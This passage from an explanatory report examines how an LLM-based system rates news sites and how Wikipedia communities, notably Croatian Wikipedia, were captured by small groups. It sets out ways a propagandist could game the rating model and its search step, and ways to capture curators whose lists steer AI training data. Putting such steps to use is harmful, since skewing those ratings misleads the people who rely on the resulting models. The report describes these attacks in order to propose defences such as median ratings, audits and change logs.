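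The researchers' own system got 92% right on the same 60 sites by reading their articles without knowing the publisher's name. For each article, Llama 3.3 judges whether the claims match evidence from a Google search, whether the text is biased or propagandistic, and whether the headline is honest. The system gives recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

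A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the weighted totals, then assigns the rating. Because of the weights, one article can determine a site's rating. The political site act.tv had one article from 2025 in the data and four from 2016. The new article has a weight of 1 and each old one 0.1, so the new one makes up 71% of the total. Llama wrongly judged that article factual, which raised the site's rating from medium to high.

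The comparison with GPT-5.5 favours the system, because its decision tree was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites, and the test used the same organisation's ratings as the correct answers. The tree could learn where Media Bias/Fact Check draws the line between medium and high, while GPT-5.5 was not given those ratings to learn from. Even so, 92% on sites with new content is a good result, and it suggests that reading a site's articles works better than relying on a model's memory of the site's reputation.

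A propagandist could exploit both the sampling and the search. The data contained only one Fox News article, and because that article was neutral and accurate, the system rated the site highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating. None of the errors the researchers analysed involved a site with eight or more articles, but a new propaganda site could easily publish dozens of accurate football reports before any propaganda. In a data void, the Google search may also return copies of the claim the system is checking.

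Cost is less of an obstacle. Making four judgments on each of eight articles takes 32 model calls per site, or about 12 million for all 376,566 domains that D'Ignazi and colleagues found. A large developer could afford to do this every year.

### Models rating the sites they learned from

A model's rating of a publisher comes from its training text, which may include the publisher's own pages, what others wrote about it and Wikipedia's discussions of it. If a developer uses that rating to choose the next model's training text, a mistake can pass from one model to the next. An overrated site will supply more of the next model's text, including flattering descriptions of itself, while an underrated site may disappear from the corpus, along with the evidence that would have corrected its rating.

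Asking several models doesn't help much if they have learned the same mistakes. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models by Yang and Menczer, in which the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. If each of n raters correlates at r with the experts and at ρ with every other rater, the correlation of their average with the experts is approximately

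r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine models this is 1.5 ÷ √7.32, or 0.55, hardly better than a single model. Even an unlimited number of similar models would reach only 0.56. If the models' ratings had been correlated with each other only through their agreement with the experts' ratings, ρ would have been 0.25 and the average of nine would have reached 0.87. The models' ratings therefore have a good deal in common that the experts' ratings lack. This could be a shared error or something the experts missed, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

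Hiding the publisher's name, as Eldifrawi and colleagues did, removes part of the circularity, because the model has to judge the text and not the reputation. When they asked Llama which sites the articles came from, it identified none of the 60 correctly. But the decision tree still learned from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which English Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, so it would copy that site's mistakes instead of the editors'.

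People can break the circle by checking a random sample of the machine's ratings against the sites' actual reporting. They don't need to review every site. To estimate the share of wrong ratings to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384 sites

however many the machine has rated. English Wikipedia's volunteers, or a developer's paid staff, could manage that. But the machine's accuracy varies by language, so each language needs its own sample, and 300 languages would need about 115,000 checks by people who can read them. The Serbian sample would have to be as large as the English one, although Serbian Wikipedia has only ten active administrators.

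## How a small group can take over the curators

Each language edition of Wikipedia governs itself, so people who know the language decide how to handle sources in it. This also means that a small group can control a whole edition by winning enough positions of authority. Such a takeover of a community's positions and rules is called governance capture. An ordinary sockmaster, who secretly runs several accounts, breaks the rules and hopes the administrators won't notice, whereas in a captured community the administrators themselves slant the articles and can block anyone who objects.

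*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) borrows the idea of governance capture from research on "state capture", in which a company or faction takes over a government's decision-making for its own benefit. State capture goes further than bribing an inspector to ignore a regulation, because a business that has captured the state can write the regulation itself. The paper's main example is Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020.

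### Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely understand one another, and at first they shared a Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia. By early 2003 each language also had its own edition. The founders of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007, and other administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was almost the only active bureaucrat (an editor who can appoint and remove administrators), so anyone who wanted a post had to be on good terms with a small circle.

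A second administrator built a personal following and set up private chat channels, mainly on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on positions that it later presented on the site as settled. The Wikimedia Foundation's assessment, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, described the members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

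A steward (a volunteer with powers across all the language editions) told Kharazian and colleagues that the second administrator also installed two CheckUsers. CheckUsers don't publish the IP addresses they see, so other editors have to take their word about the data. The steward said that one of them eventually fabricated data to try to clear a member of the group.

With friendly CheckUsers in place, the group could use sockpuppets in elections with little fear of exposure. The volunteer investigator Blablubbs says in *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) that the group's leader, Kubura, had an "army of socks". There were about 80. Croatian Wikipedia has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, so even a few dozen extra votes could decide who became an administrator.

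The administrators also blocked their critics. Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when they could do this, but they often found some rule to cite. One blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, and called the remark hate speech. Others watched for new text on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted it over small faults of language or style. Blocks like these can also create an apparent consensus without changing anyone's mind. If 20 loyal editors face 60 critics, they would lose a vote, but after blocking or driving away 45 of the critics, they would win by 20 to 15.

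The best-known result was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, a fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia from 1941 to 1945. The Ustaše regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labour camp". It also gave deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians' estimates.

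Administrators had defended the Croatian term for a collection camp as a synonym for "concentration camp", but Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Croatian-language Wikipedia* says the two terms are not synonyms. The historian Hrvoje Klasić explained in 2018 that Jasenovac was partly a labour camp, but that calling it only that repeated Ustaše propaganda. A program checking the claim "Jasenovac was a labour camp" might therefore have found support for it and accepted it.

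Smallbones reports that the group also relied on biased and unreliable sources. Software that learns from editors' behaviour could have wrongly rated these sources as reliable. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a classifier that treats a source as more likely to be reliable the longer it stays in an article, and a source stays for a long time if administrators block the people who remove it.

The group probably had no reason to interfere with most Croatian Wikipedia articles. In 2011, near the start of the takeover, experts compared 250 randomly chosen articles with the national encyclopedia and judged 91% of them neutral. A developer who looked only at that figure could have concluded that the edition was reliable.

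### How the group lost control

Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the press since 2010. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to use it, and editors opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters that concern more than one edition. But the group stayed in charge for another seven years. In November 2020, after another request for comment, volunteers banned Kubura from all Wikimedia projects. Other members had lost their administrator rights by March 2021.

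The outside expert hired by the Foundation, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian, began work in February 2021, three months after Kubura was banned. That timing doesn't fit The Record's account, which credits the ban to the Foundation and its investigation. The expert's report explained the takeover but didn't end it. He called the failure of the Meta-Wiki process a "significant weakness" in how Wikipedia's communities and the Foundation govern the site. He suggested that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian communities, or even merge with the original edition, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

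### Why Serbian Wikipedia took a different path

The expert blamed the takeover partly on the split into national editions, which let people sort themselves by political outlook. But Serbian Wikipedia came from the same split, and no group took full control of it in those years. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five Croatian Wikipedia editors, four Serbian ones and several people who work across all the editions. They conclude that three conditions together made the Croatian takeover possible.

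One condition is that the edition must be worth capturing.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | Readers' devices, monthly average since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The Serbo-Croatian edition has twice as many articles as the Croatian one but half the readers. A Serbian editor described it as a place for "outcasts" who don't fit in on a national edition, so nationalists had little to gain there. Such low appeal may explain why nobody captured the two smaller communities, but the Serbian and Croatian editions were about equally attractive targets.

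Serbian and Croatian Wikipedia chose administrators differently. One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders at first made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. As a result, the posts went to people who disagreed with one another. One editor remembered the split between liberals and right-wingers as about 50–50. On Croatian Wikipedia, people got posts through personal connections.

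The remaining condition is a preference for informal rule over written rules. Serbian Wikipedia has a procedure for removing an administrator, while Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still described none in June 2021. Serbian Wikipedia also limits voting in its elections to accounts that are at least three months old and have a minimum number of recent edits, which makes it harder to bring in new sockpuppets. Serbia also has a local Wikimedia chapter, a registered nonprofit that promotes the project. Chapters don't usually get involved in article content, but they bring in outsiders who might notice a takeover.

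Open posts alone would be a weak defence, since a hostile group's recruits can also edit for a month. Kharazian and colleagues therefore rate valuable editions as low risk if they have both open posts and formal rules, medium risk if they have only one, and high risk if they have neither.

The explanation is plausible, but two valuable editions are too few to show which difference mattered. Serbian has 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so a faction needed more people to dominate the Serbian edition. Croatian Wikipedia's missing rules may also have partly resulted from the takeover, because administrators who benefit from the lack of a removal procedure are unlikely to write one.

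The evidence also has gaps. Much of the account of Serbian Wikipedia's early openness comes from the founder who introduced it, and two former administrators accused of leading the Croatian takeover didn't answer the researchers' requests. None of the three researchers is fluent in the languages, so they conducted the interviews in English.

Editors have made similar complaints about other editions. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, they described abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and articles that distorted the history of the Armenian genocide. The request for comment on these complaints ended in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, but a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems remained.

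### The Serbian bans of March 2026

Serbian Wikipedia now looks less like a success. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of its administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Three other administrators soon gave up their rights voluntarily.

The expert who studied Croatian Wikipedia had already found the Serbian edition susceptible to nationalist bias too. In 2024 the Serbian magazine Vreme pointed to nationalist accounts of the Yugoslav Wars in Serbian Wikipedia articles, and in 2025 the magazine Radar reported that the edition's pages on anti-corruption protests used pro-government language.

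As usual, the Foundation gave no public reasons. Filip Maljković, a Serbian Wikipedia administrator who sits on the local chapter's board, told Vreme that neither he nor the chapter knew how the bans had come about. Most press coverage presented the bans as action against ultra-nationalists. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues anonymously that the six had no apparent connection to one another and included supporters and opponents of the government, as well as people who had seldom edited political articles. In Vreme, another anonymous user welcomed the bans and said the site had been spreading radicalism.

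The Signpost reported that Serbian editors proposed an open letter to the Foundation on 1 April. In the comments on the article, the editor Piotr Konieczny asked how anyone could discuss a verdict that came without a rationale. Another editor replied that the public report on Croatian Wikipedia appeared more than half a year after Kubura's ban, so people could wait. A third pointed out that the complaints about Kubura had been public since 2013, so his ban had needed little explanation.

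It is hard to say what the bans mean for the comparison without knowing the Foundation's reasons. If the six worked together to slant articles, then open posts and written rules protected Serbian Wikipedia less well than its editors believed in 2022, or stopped protecting it later. If they acted separately, the edition may have been biased without a group taking it over. The bans could also have been a mistake, and a damaging one for an edition with so few active administrators. The banned editors' contributions remain visible, so researchers who read Serbian could check them for a shared slant.

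### Infiltration and threats on Chinese Wikipedia

A group can also gain control by pressuring people who already hold posts. The Foundation gave such pressure as one reason for its action on Chinese Wikipedia in September 2021. It banned seven mainland Chinese users, removed administrator rights and other privileges from 12 people, and warned 12 about canvassing in elections. Hong Kong Free Press reported that the case concerned Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group of almost 300 users that the Foundation did not recognise.

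Maggie Dennis, the Foundation's vice president, said its investigators had found "infiltration" of elected bodies and positions with access to users' personal information, and that some users had been "physically harmed" as a result. She didn't elaborate, but said the Foundation didn't believe anyone's personal information had been exposed. According to Dennis, some of those involved had won their colleagues' trust to gain access and advance an agenda, while others were already trusted, which made them targets for outsiders who wanted to exploit them.

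The group replied that the allegations were unnecessary and unsupported by evidence, and that the Foundation had banned its members without giving them a chance to respond. It also suggested that the people who complained might have had political motives. The Foundation did not accuse the Chinese government, and nobody has proved that the government directed the group. A year later, the Foundation banned 16 contributors to the Arabic and Persian editions over conflicts of interest. Seven of them were administrators of the Arabic edition.

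Open elections and written rules don't help much if someone can threaten the elected administrators. An administrator with a long, honest record may start protecting certain articles because someone has threatened a relative, and the edits would look the same as if the administrator had changed their mind. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that their three conditions don't cover this kind of government pressure.

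### Pressure from governments

Governments can also put pressure on Wikipedia openly, without gaining any positions on the site. In 2025 the US House Oversight Committee asked the Wikimedia Foundation how it deals with manipulation. The question was reasonable, given how many voters read the site, and asking it didn't change any article or rating. But editors or the Foundation could start avoiding decisions that might anger a committee. This would be hard to detect, because a cautious editor may never propose such a decision.

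In November 2026 Russia's Prosecutor General's Office accused the Wikimedia Foundation of a "targeted information campaign" to destabilise the country and warned that it could declare the Foundation an "undesirable" organisation. Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) notes that Russia has already given hundreds of groups that label, including Amnesty International and Yale University. The prosecutors gave no evidence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026).

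The Foundation can resist government pressure. When Russia fined it over articles about the invasion of Ukraine, it left them up and appealed (Fortune, 2023). But volunteers who live in Russia face greater legal risk. If the designation goes ahead, Russian authorities would block the Foundation's websites and could treat volunteering for it, or publishing texts on its sites, as taking part in its activities. Donors could face up to five years in prison and organisers up to six. Reading the sites would remain legal, but sharing a link could lead to prosecution, and Russians abroad would also be at risk.

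Fear of prosecution might affect Russian Wikipedia mainly by changing who edits it. The most fearful editors would leave first, and those who remained would be mostly emigrants, foreigners and people who expect the authorities to leave them alone. This could make the edition's judgments about Russian newspapers more or less favorable, depending on which group was largest. Russian Wikipedia's source list had only 60 entries in 2023, so even a small change in who takes part could affect much of it.

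A government can have this effect without making any demand about content. On 25 February 2026, Indonesia's communications ministry ordered internet providers to block the address that editors use to log in, because the Foundation had not registered with the government (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026, *Indonesian government blocks Wikimedia logins*). During such a block, editors in Indonesia cannot easily vote in a discussion about an Indonesian newspaper.

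### Larry Sanger and the rule against canvassing

English Wikipedia is much harder to take over than a small edition, but its critics say insiders already control it. The ban on Larry Sanger, the site's co-founder, shows why both sides can cite the same rule as evidence.

On Friday 19 June 2026, Sanger asked editors to approve a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a team of contributors who would seek more transparent decisions and a wider range of usable sources. He then posted a link to the discussion on social media. Editors accused him of canvassing, and by Monday they had banned him from the site. They also cited a podcast interview in which he urged people who saw anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join his project and "learn how to play the game".

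The administrator who closed the discussion found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia. According to *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), many editors also worried that he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Some wanted a lesser penalty, such as keeping him out of policy discussions, but didn't win enough support. After an argument about procedure, the discussion ran for ten more hours to reach its full length, and a second administrator then reinstated the ban.

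Sanger denies the accusations. In *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026), he says he used social media to recruit members for the project, which he believes the rules allow, and to keep his followers informed, but never asked them to take his side. He also says he doesn't want anyone to expose editors' identities. In his view, a mob ousted him without formal charges or any separation between prosecutors and judges.

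The rule against canvassing is meant to stop one person's followers from outnumbering the usual participants in a discussion. In an opinion piece in the same issue as the report by Bri and colleagues, the Dutch editor Lodewijk writes that 150 participants is a meaningful turnout for a policy discussion on English Wikipedia. Sanger has about 90,000 followers on X, and if only one in 500 had joined in, there would have been 180 of them. The closer could have discounted new accounts, but would still have had to read and sort the comments.

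Yet a rule against outside recruitment favours insiders. Lodewijk argues that when the same few people decide everything, each new proposal sounds to them like criticism of something they built, so newcomers give up and the group stays small. He blames a format that takes so much reading and time that only enthusiasts persist. He thinks editors argue well, and he isn't describing a conspiracy.

In 2013 the historian Robert Kurelić urged more people to edit Croatian Wikipedia because its administrators were using it to promote their own politics. This was good advice, but under a strict rule against canvassing, those administrators could have blocked everyone who followed it.

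How people apply the rule is therefore a better guide than its wording to whether it protects a community or only its insiders. English Wikipedia's editors debated Sanger's ban in public and published a rationale, and its Arbitration Committee has punished improper recruiting on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This is evidence against the idea that one faction has captured the site. However, Sanger is right that the people who accuse someone on a noticeboard can also help decide the case. A stronger test would be whether editors who share his views and follow the rules can get a source's rating changed.

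### Protecting a list that AI models use

If several AI developers relied on one source list, capturing it would become more rewarding. Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and is worth g for each model that uses the list. With n models, it pays when

p × n × g > c

Suppose an attempt to take over the curators costs 100, has a 10% chance of success and would gain the attacker 200 for each model that relies on the curators' ratings. The expected gain is 20 with one model, which is less than the cost, but 200 with ten. An attacker may not need to capture the whole community, because a discussion with two participants can count towards an entry on Wikipedia's list.

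A private list at each company would reduce this incentive, but a takeover would be harder to see. Croatian editors could document what was happening because Wikipedia keeps public records of edits and blocks. With a private list, one email from a manager, a large customer or a government might be enough to lower a newspaper's rating. Outsiders would notice only that the company's chatbot cited the newspaper less often, which could happen for many reasons.

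A developer could instead combine several lists and use the median rating, the one in the middle. Suppose three lists all give a propaganda site 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone captures one of them and raises its rating to 0.9. The average rises to 0.43, but the median stays at 0.2. If each list independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is

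3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If two of the lists copy their ratings from the third, capturing that one is enough, and the chance is back to 10%. The lists should also come from different countries, so that no single government can put pressure on all of them.

Comparing language editions would have worked for Jasenovac, where four other large editions contradicted the Croatian article. It would work less well for a local newspaper that only one community has rated. In 2023, for example, few of the sites on Russian Wikipedia's list were also on the English one. A developer could treat a rating from only one community as provisional.

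Published reasons let outsiders check a decision. Without them, outsiders can conclude little, as the Serbian bans show. But publishing reasons doesn't prevent a takeover by itself, since the Croatian administrators also gave reasons for their blocks. It can also be dangerous when the evidence comes from people who could be harmed, which the Foundation said was the case on Chinese Wikipedia. Source ratings rarely raise this problem, because the reasons for them should mostly be articles that the publisher got wrong, which a developer can list without naming anyone who complained.

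Appeals help only if they reach someone outside the group. Blocked editors could get little help on Croatian Wikipedia because the administrators had taken over its system for settling disputes. Meta-Wiki was outside the group's control, but its discussions took years to produce a result. A publisher that appeals a rating therefore needs judges whom the raters didn't choose, with the power to overturn the rating and a deadline for ruling on the appeal.

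If a developer waited before adopting new ratings, for example by 90 days, it would have time to notice that hundreds of recruits had swung a vote. The delay would not have helped with Croatian Wikipedia, where the group held power for almost a decade. It would also let a newspaper keep its good rating for three months after a propagandist bought it. The developer could apply downgrades immediately and delay only upgrades, but then an attacker could get an honest newspaper downgraded overnight.

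Alerts on sudden shifts, like delays, don't protect against slow changes. If an alarm goes off when a rating moves by more than 0.1 in a quarter, a group that raises it by 0.02 each quarter can take a site from 0.2 to 1 in ten years without triggering it. The software should therefore also compare each rating with its value several years earlier. It could also warn the developer when most decisions come from a few accounts or when many long-standing participants leave or lose their accounts. Croatian Wikipedia had almost no active bureaucrats besides one, which would have been an early warning. Honest reforms and resignations can also set off these alerts, so an alert should lead to a review rather than an automatic reversal.

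For a private list, the reviewers would need a log of every change, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The developer could publish a hash of the log each month, so nobody could later rewrite an old entry without the reviewers noticing. The log wouldn't reveal an order given by phone, but the person who approved the change would have to put some reason in writing.

An outside expert who knew the language reviewed Croatian Wikipedia and explained what had gone wrong, but he started after the group's leader had gone. Regular reviews would be more useful than one prompted by a scandal, and they shouldn't rely on random samples alone. Suppose the group had distorted 1,000 of Croatian Wikipedia's 213,000 articles. A random sample of 384 would contain about two of them on average and have a one-in-six chance of containing none. Reviewers would find far more distorted articles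 by choosing subjects that local politicians fight over, such as the history of the Second World War.
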